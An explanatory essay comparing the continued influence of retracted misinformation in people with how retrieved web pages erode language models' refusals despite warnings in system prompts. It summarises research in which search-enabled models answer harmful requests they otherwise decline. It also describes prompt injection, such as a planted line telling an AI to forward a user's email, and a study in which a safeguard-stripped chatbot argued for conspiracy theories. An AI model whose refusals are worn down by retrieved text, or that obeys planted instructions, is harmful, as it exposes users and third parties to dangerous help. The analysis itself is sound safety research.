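# Does the continued influence of retracted misinformation in people predict how retrieved web pages affect a model's refusals after a warning?

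## What is being compared, and how would one effect predict the other?

People often keep using information in their reasoning after a retraction (a later statement that the information was wrong), even when they remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes the standard experiment. A participant reads in a news report that a warehouse fire began among chemicals stored in a closet, and a few messages later reads that there were no chemicals. When the researcher then asks what could have caused the explosions, the participant still blames the chemicals.

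Language models that can search the web show an effect that looks similar. A model may decline a harmful request without a search tool, but answer the same request after reading a web page, even when its operator's instructions tell it to check for ethical problems. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, measured this loss of refusals in five small models and found that safety instructions generally restored only part of it.

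Warnings have a partial effect on people too. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) warned readers at the outset that they might be misled. The readers relied less on the retracted information but still relied on it to some extent. Psychologists have studied this continued influence since the late 1980s, while research on how retrieved pages affect refusals is only a few years old. If the effect in people predicted the effect in models, developers could use much of what psychologists have learned about which warnings work.

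### How text reaches a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is to follow. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build the answer. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called parameters, and they normally don't change while people use it.

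Anything specific to one conversation can therefore only come from the context, which is all the text a model can read when it produces its next word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code that the model retains nothing between requests. The tool resends the whole context each time, with the new material at the end.

The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or operator. For example, an airline might use one to keep its assistant from discussing the weather. OpenAI calls the instructions it writes "system" messages and those its customers write "developer" messages, but people commonly call both "system prompts".

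Retrieval adds a further kind of text. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to fetch web pages. The steps are these:

1. The system prompt lists the available tools, and the user's request follows it.
2. The model produces a search query addressed to a tool, where it might otherwise have produced an answer.
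3. The tool runs, and the software appends the result to the conversation as a new message.
4. The model runs again on the longer context, and either calls a tool once more or answers.

Retrieved text, meaning the pages or passages that a search or fetch tool adds to the context while the model answers, tends to come last, after the system prompt and the request. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a compatible order for Claude: tool descriptions, then the system prompt, then the messages. Some products instead search before the model produces anything and place the passages beside the request.

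This order matters a good deal for the comparison with people. A caution in the system prompt comes before the text it concerns, like the pre-exposure warning a researcher gives before someone reads material that may be wrong. A retraction comes afterwards, so its nearest equivalent for a model would be a note that the operator's software adds below the retrieved page. The model also has the exact words of the caution in its context when it answers, while a reader of the fire report has to rely on memory, because Connor Desai and Reimers did not let participants turn back to earlier messages.

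"Warning" also covers several different instructions in the model research. A prompt may ask the model to treat retrieved text with caution, to check its answer for safety, or to disregard the text. Yu and colleagues tested two instructions, both safety checks. One had the model consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a search query, and the other had it review its answer for accuracy and ethical alignment. Neither described the pages as unreliable, although warnings to human readers typically do.

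### What a refusal is

A model trained only to continue text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it declines certain requests. This tendency is stored in the model's parameters, which retrieval does not change. When a model declines a request without a web page but answers it with one, only the context differs.

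Many replies fall somewhere between refusing and answering. OpenAI wants its models to withhold detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities, but it allows a general, factual overview of many of the same subjects and encourages models to offer safer help along with a refusal. A refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines to fulfil, therefore depends on how researchers classify these in-between replies. Testing only harmful requests is also not enough, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly.

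### Ordinary pages and planted instructions

The subject here is ordinary web pages: encyclopedia articles, news reports and forum posts written for people to read. Much of the public discussion of web-reading models instead concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page for a model to follow, such as a line at the foot of an article telling any AI system that reads it to forward the user's email. Yu and colleagues let their models search Wikipedia or the open web, and the models refused less often even though no one had planted anything in the pages.

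Defences against prompt injection don't fully address how retrieved web pages affect refusals. Developers train models to rank their sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system first, then developer, user and tool, and uses training tasks in which an instruction from a lower source would undo one from a higher source. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise asks it to treat instructions inside search results as information, not as commands. But an encyclopedia article on a poison contains only information, which the model is supposed to use, so a rule about whose instructions to follow gives little guidance on how to treat it.

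One sentence in OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes closer. It states that a model should not let lower-level content, including tool outputs, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Read broadly, that covers an ordinary page that makes a refusal less likely. But this is a goal, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the *Model Spec* is not a claim that the company's models already behave this way perfectly.

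### The residual share

Psychologists count how often readers refer to the discredited cause, while safety researchers count how many requests a model declines. Comparing the results requires a measure without units. A simple one is the residual share, which is the fraction of the original effect that remains after a warning or retraction. It is 0 if the effect is gone and 1 if the warning or retraction did not reduce it.

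For people, the calculation requires three groups of readers. One reads the false cause and its retraction, another reads the false cause without a retraction, and a control group never reads the false cause.

residual share = (reliance after retraction − reliance with no misinformation) / (reliance with no retraction − reliance with no misinformation)

The control group accounts for guessing, since some readers would suspect chemicals in any warehouse fire, whatever the report said. Not every study includes such a group. Connor Desai and Reimers's first experiment compared corrected reports with an uncorrected one, so it can show that corrections lowered reliance but not what fraction of it remained. The figure for a pre-exposure warning replaces "reliance after retraction" with the reliance of readers who received both the warning and the retraction. In Ecker and colleagues' experiments,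 warned readers still received the retraction later in the story. By contrast, a model that reads a web page under a cautionary system prompt usually gets no retraction.

Let B be the model's refusal rate without retrieved text (the baseline), R the rate with retrieved text, and W the rate with retrieved text and a warning in the prompt.

residual share = (B − W) / (B − R)

The subtractions run the other way round because misinformation raises reliance while retrieval lowers refusals. Otherwise the two formulas are the same.

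In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 200 harmful requests. Without retrieval it refuses 180 of them, so B is 0.90. With a search tool it refuses 120, so R is 0.60. With the search tool and an instruction to check its answers for safety it refuses 160, so W is 0.80. Retrieval lowered the refusal rate by 0.30, and with the instruction the rate is still 0.10 below B. The residual share is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33.

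Values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means the model refused even less with the warning than without it. A value below 0 means it refused more than it did before it had any page to read. This may be because a stern instruction can make a model decline more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. B, R and W are not enough to distinguish that effect from a real repair of the damage retrieval did. The researcher also needs to measure the model's refusals with the warning and no retrieved text, and ideally to test a set of harmless requests as well.

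The ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator, B − R, is close to zero. Suppose the model had refused 180 requests without retrieval, 176 with it, and 178 with retrieval and the warning. The residual share would be 0.5. Two more refusals under the warning would make it 0, and two fewer would make it 1. In the earlier version of the example, the same changes would have moved the share only to 0.30 or 0.37.

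One such case comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on requests that invite discrimination. They recorded a refusal rate of 0.65 without retrieval and 0.58 with each of two web-search set-ups, all with 95 per cent intervals of plus or minus 0.06. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.07 has an interval of roughly plus or minus 0.085, which includes zero. With the safety prompts, the two set-ups had refusal rates of 0.57 and 0.54, which give residual shares of 1.14 and 1.57. The gap between those shares is almost meaningless because both are calculated by dividing by the uncertain 0.07. For results like these, it is better to compare the three refusal rates directly than to use the ratio.

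### Three senses of "predict"

Whether the human effect predicts the behaviour of models depends on what one asks of a prediction.

In the least demanding sense, one effect predicts the other if both show the same pattern, in which exposure changes behaviour, a warning reverses some of the change, and the residual share is between 0 and 1. This is weak evidence because most remedies work only in part. Somebody who had never heard of the continued influence effect would also have guessed that a line of caution in a system prompt helps a bit but does not solve the problem. Closely matching numbers would be stronger evidence, but the residual share depends on the story, the wording of the warning and the model, so with enough studies of both effects, some pair of figures will agree by chance.

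One effect would predict the other in a more useful sense if both responded in the same way to the same manipulations. Ecker and colleagues found that a specific warning, which explained the continued influence effect in detail, helped people more than a general reminder that facts often go unchecked, and that adding a plausible alternative explanation for the event helped further. Connor Desai and Reimers found no evidence that explaining whether the misinformation came from a lie or a mistake helps more than just saying that it was false. These results suggest testable forecasts about refusals. A detailed prompt-based warning about how retrieved text affects refusals should leave a smaller residual share than a vague one, and explaining why a page is unreliable should add little to saying that it is.

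Some findings in people have no obvious counterpart in models. In the fire story, an alternative explanation gives the reader another cause to replace the chemicals. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a model that has read an accurate page and has to decline a request. Where nobody can name a counterpart, the human finding does not predict anything about models, and failing to find the effect in them would not be evidence against it.

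In the most demanding sense, one effect predicts the other because both have the same cause. Psychologists mostly attribute continued influence to memory, saying that the reader either recalls the misinformation without the correction or never works the correction into a mental picture of the event. For their models, Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved content may shift the task from judging a request to summarising material, or that the instruction to search and answer may outweigh the instruction to be safe. These explanations seem different, but both are still hypotheses, and a fair comparison would have to examine what each process does rather than the terms used to describe it.

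A shared cause would be the most useful finding, because it would support forecasts about warnings that nobody has yet tried on either people or models. But an operator choosing the wording of a system prompt only needs to rank the options correctly, which would be possible if people and models responded similarly to the same manipulations, even for unrelated reasons. Inferring a shared cause from similar responses is risky, because models learn from text that people wrote and might reproduce a human pattern of responses without the human process behind it. Different causes could produce the same refusal rates, so evidence for a shared cause has to come at least partly from examining the model's internals.

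## How strongly do people keep using retracted information, and why?

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote the story of the warehouse fire for an experiment they published in 1988. In their version, the closet supposedly held cans of paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Participants who had read the retraction still mentioned the paint and gas, or gave answers consistent with them, more often than people who were never told about them. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, repeated the experiment and varied when participants read the retraction. They named the continued influence effect in a longer article in 1994.

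### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of thirteen short messages, one to a page. The students read at their own pace and could not turn back. In the story an alarm comes in from a stationery warehouse, fire takes hold in the storage hall, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. Three groups then read different things about that closet:

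- The control group read in message five that the closet was empty, and nothing later contradicted this.
- The delayed group read in message five that the closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and in message twelve that it had in fact been empty.
- The immediate group read the same claim in message five and the retraction in message six.

The police investigator made the retraction in a second message about the fire. Other messages described details of the fire, including explosions and toxic fumes, that paint and gas would explain fairly well.

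Afterwards the students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. It had ten questions about facts in the messages, ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse the claim, and finally two about whether the student had noticed any correction or contradiction. The researchers scored memory separately from inference, so they could distinguish students who had forgotten the retraction from those who remembered it but still used the paint and gas in their inferences.

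A coder who did not know the students' groups counted the answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas. The control group averaged 1.3 such answers, the delayed group 3.5 and the immediate group 4.0. Uncontradicted mentions of the paint or the cylinders averaged 1.0, 2.7 and 3.5, in the same order. Every student in the delayed group and 91 per cent of the immediate group recalled the retraction. The pattern held when Johnson and Seifert excluded the students who did not recall it. The groups remembered the rest of the story equally well.

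The result for the immediate group was new. These students learned about the explosions and the fumes only after reading that the closet was empty, so they seem to have explained them with a cause they already knew to be false. Until then, the usual explanation was that readers draw conclusions from a false claim before it is retracted and then fail to find and undo them all, but the immediate group had almost no time to draw any.

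### Replacing the cause

The 1992 experiment had no group that read the claim without a retraction, so we can't calculate a residual share from it. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) added such a group and also tested whether it helps to give readers another cause for the fire. After the retraction, some of the 81 students read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious emptied drums, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of answers or mentions per student.

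| What the group read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a bare denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare denial had almost no effect. With the last group as the baseline, the residual share is (4.14 − 2.10) / (4.32 − 2.10), or 0.92. The replacement cause lowered it to 0.23. The last group is an imperfect baseline for the bare denial, since its members had arson to write about and the bare-denial group did not. This hardly affects the result, because 4.14 and 4.32 are so close that any baseline between 0 and 3 gives a share between 0.86 and 0.96.

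A replacement cause clearly helped on the inference questions, but the residual share for direct mentions remained high, at 1.08 after the bare denial and 0.93 after the replacement cause. One reason may be that Johnson and Seifert counted mentions in the free summaries as well as in the questionnaire. A student who retold the early message about the closet but forgot to add that the police had withdrawn it would raise the count without having reasoned from the message. The answers to inference questions are therefore the better guide to what people do with retracted information.

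### How large is the effect on average?

These were small experiments with students at one university. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the 1994 version online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six inference questions. Those who had read the claim and its retraction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers involving the paint and gas, while the control group gave 15.8. An even split would have given those answers 15 points, so the control group hardly favored them.

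The difference is 0.69 standard deviations (a statistic called d), less than half the 1.52 found in the original study. Because there were so few participants, the 95 per cent interval is wide, running from 0.08 to 1.29. The effect is probably real, but the original estimate of its size was probably too high.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give even smaller figures. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was a correlation of only −0.05 (a d of about 0.1) and was barely statistically significant. A small remaining effect can still be a large share of the original if the misinformation had little effect to begin with, so this result doesn't mean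 that corrections remove nearly all of the effect.

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, measured how far corrections reduce belief in misinformation. The average correlation was 0.35, but it was 0.48 for misinformation invented by researchers and only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Experiments with invented stories like the fire may therefore make correction look easier than it is for beliefs people have held for years.

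These two measures are easy to confuse, as a recent dispute shows. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful, with a d of 0.19 that did not differ reliably from zero. After corrections to the data, the figure was 0.11. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined two different effects, how far belief falls after a correction and how far it stays above the level of people who never saw the misinformation. Chan and Albarracín had entered the second effect with a minus sign, so if a correction removes exactly half of a false belief, the average is zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses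 five, and concludes that the diet had no effect.

Simmons separately estimated the effects of correction (d = 0.48) and persistence (d = 0.39) in the same data. Chan and Albarracín (2025), replying to Butler and colleagues, defended the pooled figure as a measure of whether correction outweighs misinformation, but they also reported a correction effect of 0.39, clearly above zero. The critics are right that the pooled figure shows a rough balance between corrections and misinformation, not that corrections fail.

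The separate figures also give a rough estimate of the share of misinformation's effect that survives a correction. The full effect is the part that a correction removes (0.48) plus the part that persists (0.39), so the share is 0.39 / (0.48 + 0.39), or about 0.45. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Chan and Albarracín note that just 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects, so the two numbers come largely from different studies. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions, with weak corrections missing from one literature and weak persistence from the other. Simmons advises against citing either of his averages because the underlying studies differ so much.

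Another rule of thumb gives a similar range. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) reports that a simple retraction typically halves the number of references to the misinformation. That count includes references people would have made without seeing the claim. If references fall from 4 to 2, and people who never saw the claim make 1, the claim's effect falls from 3 references to 1, so the residual share is a third. Shares between a third and a half therefore seem typical of simple retractions, and the 0.92 in the fire experiment is unusually high.

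### A gap in the story

One explanation for why retracted information still influences people is that they build a mental model, a picture of what caused what, as they read a report. Without the paint and gas, the explosions and fumes in the fire story have no cause. Readers may prefer a complete account that they know to be wrong to a correct but incomplete one. If so, a replacement cause should help much more than a bare denial, as it did, and retracted information should persist only if it explains something.

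Johnson and Seifert's 1993 paper tested the second prediction in another experiment, with 61 students. One group read that the paint and gas were in the closet, with no retraction. A second group read the same claim and a retraction. A third group read that the closet was empty and that the paint and gas were on sale in a shop across the street, whose manager had raised the alarm. The groups averaged 3.88, 3.40 and 1.13 answers that fitted the paint and gas. Four in five of the third group could say what the shop sold when asked, so they remembered the information, but few of them used it to explain the fire.

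The meta-analyses also support this explanation. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, and Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.55 for appeals to coherence, compared with an overall average of 0.35.

A gap in the story can't be the whole explanation, though. Swire and colleagues point out that continued influence also appears with free-standing claims, such as that ostriches hide their heads in the sand. Dropping that belief leaves no event unexplained. In the replacement result, some of the drop from 4.14 to 2.60 may also have come simply from students having something else to write, such as "petrol", when asked what caused the explosions.

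### A claim that comes back without its "false" tag

Swire and colleagues tested an explanation based on two kinds of remembering, familiarity and recollection. Familiarity is a fast, automatic sense of having met something before. Recollection is slower and takes effort, but it also brings back the context, including whether the claim was true. A retraction in effect tags the claim as false. If recollection fails, people remember the claim without the tag, and it may even feel truer because it is familiar.

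If this explanation is right, a retraction should wear off over days, because recollection fades faster than familiarity. Older people, whose recollection is on average less efficient, should forget sooner that the information was retracted. A detailed retraction should last longer because it gives the reader more to recollect.

In the experiments, participants rated how strongly they believed various claims, read brief or detailed explanations that confirmed the true ones and retracted the false ones, and rated the claims again, either immediately or after a delay. Over one week, belief in the facts held up better than disbelief in the myths, especially among older adults. This is expected if familiarity and recollection both support belief in facts but have opposite effects on belief in myths. Detailed explanations made the changes in belief last longer, also as predicted. But the advantage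 of facts over myths did not hold over three weeks, and a steady loss of tags doesn't obviously explain why.

The fire experiments are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Nearly all the students in 1992 remembered the retraction. The tag may still have been missing when they answered a question about explosions, since such a question doesn't prompt people to recollect a correction the way a question about corrections does. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the 1993 results so easily. Students who also read about arson relied less on the paint and gas than those who read a bare denial, even though fewer of them later recalled the denial (75 per cent against 95 per cent).

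In experiments that Connor Desai and Reimers published in 2019, as Laurent and colleagues describe them, the control group read only the retraction, which stated that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas cylinders had been empty. These participants referred to the paint and gas as often as those who had also read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that mentioning the materials, even to deny they were there, had made people think of them. Laurent and colleagues object that the lack of difference may instead mean that the retraction worked. Deciding between these explanations would require another group that read about neither paint nor gas.

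### A retraction that stays separate

People may also store a retraction without connecting it to the story. They then know that the police sent a second message, but their mental model of the event is still the one they built from the first. Connor Desai and Reimers distinguish this from a missing tag, where people recall the claim without its correction. When the mental model hasn't changed, people may have corrected the particular fact but still keep the understanding of the event that they formed around it.

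Many psychologists treat this failure to integrate the retraction and the gap in the story as parts of a single theory, but the two explanations make different predictions. If the gap is the problem, readers will hold on to the claim until they have another cause, even when they clearly see the contradiction. Anything that brings the claim and the retraction together should help if the problem is integration, even without a new cause.

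The evidence on timing is mixed. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when they come some time after the misinformation, which fits the idea that delay makes a retraction harder to integrate. But in the 1992 experiment, the immediate group read the retraction on the next page and still relied on the paint and gas as much as the delayed group did. Other researchers have moved the story to a new location before the retraction, which should also make the retraction harder to integrate. The move made no difference in one experiment and reduced continued influence in another, the opposite of what they expected.

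Integration and familiarity also lead to opposite advice on whether a retraction should repeat the claim, because repetition makes the contradiction easier to notice but also makes the claim more familiar. In the fire experiments, the wording mattered little. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found continued influence whether the retraction named the paint and gas again or referred to them indirectly. Johnson and Seifert found slightly fewer mentions after a plain denial than after one in a subordinate clause, but the difference could have been due to chance.

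### Reasons to doubt the retraction

Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) argue in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* that continued influence can be reasonable, whereas the explanations so far all treat it as a mistake. A reader who has two contradictory reports about the warehouse, and can't check what happened there, has no obvious reason to accept the later report completely.

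Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a degree of belief in response to evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after both reports = initial odds × L1 × L2

L1 is the probability of the first report if there was paint, divided by its probability if there was none. L2 is the same ratio for the retraction, given that the first report has appeared. L1 is above 1 and L2 is below 1. Belief returns exactly to where it started only if their product is 1.

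A reader can keep some belief in a retracted report without making an error, as an invented example shows. The reader starts with a probability of 0.20 that the closet held paint, or odds of 0.25. The first report has an L1 of 4, which raises the odds to 1 and the probability to 0.50. A retraction with an L2 of 1/4 would return the probability to 0.20. But if the reader suspects that the owner pressured the police to protect an insurance claim, the retraction might have an L2 of only 1/2. The odds would then end at 0.5 and the probability at 0.33. That leaves a residual share of about 0.44, close to what the meta-analytic figures suggest.

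How far this excuses the students in the fire experiment depends on how they understood the second message. If they took it as a competing report, they should still have given the first report some weight. If they took it as the investigator withdrawing his own earlier statement because he had better information, the first report was no longer evidence, and they were wrong to use it. The wording of the story favours the second reading, though it doesn't explain how the error arose.

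Readers seem to weigh sources in roughly this way. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, and less well when people first heard it from a credible source. Madsen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which distrust of the person making the retraction was a main reason for disbelieving it. The best-known result in favour of the gap, that people accept a retraction more easily when given a replacement cause, also fits the rational account. Petrol-soaked rags are evidence for a different explanation of the fire, so they make paint in the closet less necessary as a cause.

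Other results suggest that doubt about the retraction is not the main reason people keep using retracted information. A bare denial can leave people wondering why anyone mentioned paint if there was none. *The Implications of Corrections* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994) tested retractions that answered this question, for example by saying that an expected delivery of paint had never arrived. According to Connor Desai and Reimers, these differed only marginally in effectiveness from retractions without an explanation. Connor Desai and Reimers also tested retractions that attributed the misinformation to a lie or an honest mistake, and these worked no better than a plain one. If doubt were the main cause, removing a reason for it should have helped more.

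Madsen and colleagues also tested the argument directly. They asked 101 people how reliable various sources were and how likely each source was to make a false report. They fed the average answers into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that can be updated by Bayes' rule. The network predicted that after a retraction, belief in the original claim would stay above its starting level while trust in the sources fell. Participants did lose trust in the sources, but their belief in the claim fell below its starting level, further than their own assumptions justified. The paper says in one place that participants' answers to the comprehension questions showed continued influence and in another that they showed none, so that part of the evidence is hard to use.

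*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) again challenged the assumption that continued influence must be an error. In an analysis of individual participants, many accepted the assumptions under which continued influence is rational, but very few could carry out the full calculation. The rational account seems better at showing when continued influence would be justified than at describing what readers do.

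None of the four explanations accounts for all the results, and more than one can be true at once. For example, a reader might doubt a retraction at first and forget it a few days later.

### When a correction works fully

For some years psychologists worried that corrections could backfire by strengthening the false belief. A summary in Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), *Misinformation and Its Correction*, listed three such backfire effects. Repeating a myth might make it more familiar, too many counterarguments might put people off, and evidence that threatens someone's worldview might make them hold the false belief more firmly. The summary advised communicators to avoid repeating the myth.

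Five years later Swire and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that review, found no clear demonstration of the familiarity backfire effect in the peer-reviewed literature. The most frequently cited study was an unpublished manuscript about a flyer on flu vaccines. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people mistook 15 per cent of the myths for facts, but no figures were available for people who had not read it, so nobody could tell whether it had increased belief in the myths. There is some evidence of backfire when a correction threatens a strongly held view, for instance among people already worried about vaccine safety, but this is the exception. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and cites successful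 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

A correction sometimes more than undoes the effect of misinformation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points among participants who heard the case for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against.

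The researchers then told the first group that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. Measured from each person's starting belief, the residual share is about −0.43. A second study with the ordinary GPT-4o found the same pattern, with belief ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

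This correction was much stronger than one line from a police investigator, because it was a conversation that addressed the person's own chosen theory and went through the false claims in detail. It probably also gave people new reasons to reject the theory, so their belief before the experiment may be too high a baseline for detecting continued influence. People who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their start, about six points lower than those who heard the case for it and then the debriefing. The two conversations were not designed for that comparison, but the gap is consistent with some continued influence.

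The study also measured belief by asking about it directly, whereas continued influence often shows up mainly in answers to indirect questions. In the 1993 experiment with the shop across the street, 64.5 per cent of the students mentioned the paint and gas at least once without contradicting it, but only 13.1 per cent named them when asked what was responsible for the fire. Part of that difference arises because the story offers faulty wiring as an obvious answer. Still, people can sincerely say they no longer believe a claim and keep using it to answer other questions, and Costello and colleagues' debriefing result does not rule that out.

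## How far do warnings and instructions to disregard help people?

A retraction reaches people after they have already used the false claim to make sense of an event. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested warnings given before people had read anything, in two experiments with psychology undergraduates.

### The minibus accident

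The first experiment had 125 students in five groups of 25. They all read fourteen short messages about a minibus crash, one to a page, and could not turn back to earlier pages. In message four, the police said that the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. One group read nothing that contradicted this. The other four groups read in message eleven that the passengers were not elderly. One of those four was also told that the passengers were college hockey players on their way home from a victory party.

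Two of the groups that read the plain retraction had seen a warning before the story. One group read a general warning that the media sometimes publish without checking their facts, with a request to read the story and answer the questions carefully. The other read a specific warning that people go on relying on information after it has been retracted. The examples were the lasting belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and jurors' use of evidence that a court has excluded. This group was also asked to answer without relying on any outdated information.

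After fifteen minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered nine questions that required inferences, such as why the uninjured passengers had trouble getting up the embankment. They also answered nine questions about facts and two about whether they had noticed a correction. A scorer who did not know which group each student was in counted the answers that depended on the passengers being old, such as that they were too frail to climb out. The highest possible score was 20.

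The second experiment used the same story with 92 new students, all of whom read the specific warning first. One group read that the passengers were elderly, with no retraction. Another read the retraction together with the news about the hockey players. A third read about hockey players from the start and never mentioned elderly passengers, so the baseline was zero.

| What the group read | Mean references to elderly passengers | Residual share |
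|---|---|---|
| No warning, no retraction | 5.06 | 1 |
| Retraction | 4.04 | 0.80 |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 | 0.66 |
| Specific warning, then retraction | 2.12 | 0.42 |
| Retraction with the hockey players | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Specific warning, no retraction (second experiment) | 4.64 | 0.92 |
| Specific warning, then retraction with the hockey players (second experiment) | 1.04 | 0.21 |

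The specific warning worked about as well as a factual alternative, which until then had been the most reliable remedy. This is useful because a warning can be written without knowing what really happened. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but 17 of the 42 students who received both still referred to elderly passengers at least once.

The group that read the general warning scored a little lower than the group with only a retraction, but with 25 people in each, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Among the students who recalled the retraction, the general warning did make a reliable difference. Ecker and colleagues infer that being vaguely alert helps people only if they fully notice the correction when it arrives.

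The shares are approximate because the baseline group knew that the passengers were young athletes. Readers who didn't know the passengers' age might have guessed from the slow rescue that some were frail. If they had referred to frailty once on average, the order would be the same, with shares of 0.75 for the retraction, 0.58 with the general warning and 0.28 with the specific one.

Ecker and colleagues checked whether the warning lowered the misinformation count simply by making people cautious, so that they wrote less about everything. Warned students produced as many ideas as unwarned ones and remembered the other facts equally well, so the warning specifically affected the misinformation count.

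The specific warning was also the only one to give examples and the only one to tell people outright not to use outdated information. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of that instruction, so an operator who wanted to copy the successful warning would have to copy all of it.

### Why it matters that the warning came first

Ecker and colleagues tested this warning only before the story, because of research on other memory errors. In one task, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and about half of them later recall "sleep", which was not on the list. Telling people about this effect before they see the list reliably reduces the error, while telling them afterwards helps less. In research on witnesses who pick up false details from leading questions, early warnings also clearly help, but the results for late warnings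 are mixed.

A warning given before the story can help in two ways. It can prepare readers to mark a claim as false when they read the retraction, and it can make them check their memories more carefully when they answer. A warning given after the story can help only in the second way. Lewandowsky gave much the same explanation some years later on the blog *Shaping Tomorrow's World*. He also described a study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which some false headlines carried a label saying that fact-checkers disputed them. When people saw these headlines again, they rated them as more accurate than false headlines that were new to them. A label beside a claim therefore doesn't always outweigh the familiarity of having read it before.

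The minibus experiment is the nearest counterpart to a system prompt in the human research, because its warning also came first. A forecast for models based on the plain retraction would start with a residual share of 0.80 from the minibus story or 0.92 from the fire story. A forecast based on the specific warning would start at 0.42.

The students behind that lower figure had received a retraction as well as a warning, so they knew exactly which claim to drop. A model with a cautionary system prompt usually isn't told which claim to drop, so the closest row in the table is the specific warning without a retraction. Students in that condition made 4.64 references, against 5.06 with no warning at all. The warning alone seems to have changed very little, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

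Those students made no mistake, because the warning was about relying on outdated information and nothing in their version of the story was outdated. Their result shows that a warning about a type of information does little until people can tell which information it applies to. Similarly, warnings in the word-list research worked mainly when the missing word was easy to identify. A model might be able to recognise by itself which part of a page bears on a harmful request, and then it would need no separate signal. If it can't, the human results predict that a caution in the system prompt will recover few of the lost refusals, however firmly the operator words it.

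### Evidence that jurors may not use

The students had good reason to drop the claim that the minibus passengers were elderly, because it was false. But much of what a model reads before answering a harmful request is accurate, and the operator wants the model to set it aside for other reasons. Courts regularly face this problem. A witness may blurt out something the jury should not hear, or a judge may decide during the trial that the police obtained a recording illegally. The judge can then tell jurors to ignore evidence they have already heard, which the legal scholar David Sklansky (2013) calls an "instruction to disregard" in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*.

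Inadmissible evidence of this kind, such as a confession that the police recorded without a warrant, may well be true. Jurors have to reach the verdict they would have reached without it, just as an operator might want a model to refuse whatever it would have refused before it read the page. The timing differs, however, because the judge speaks after the jurors have heard the evidence. Juror research therefore resembles the model's situation in the status of the information and the minibus experiment resembles it in the order of events, but no human study here resembles it in both.

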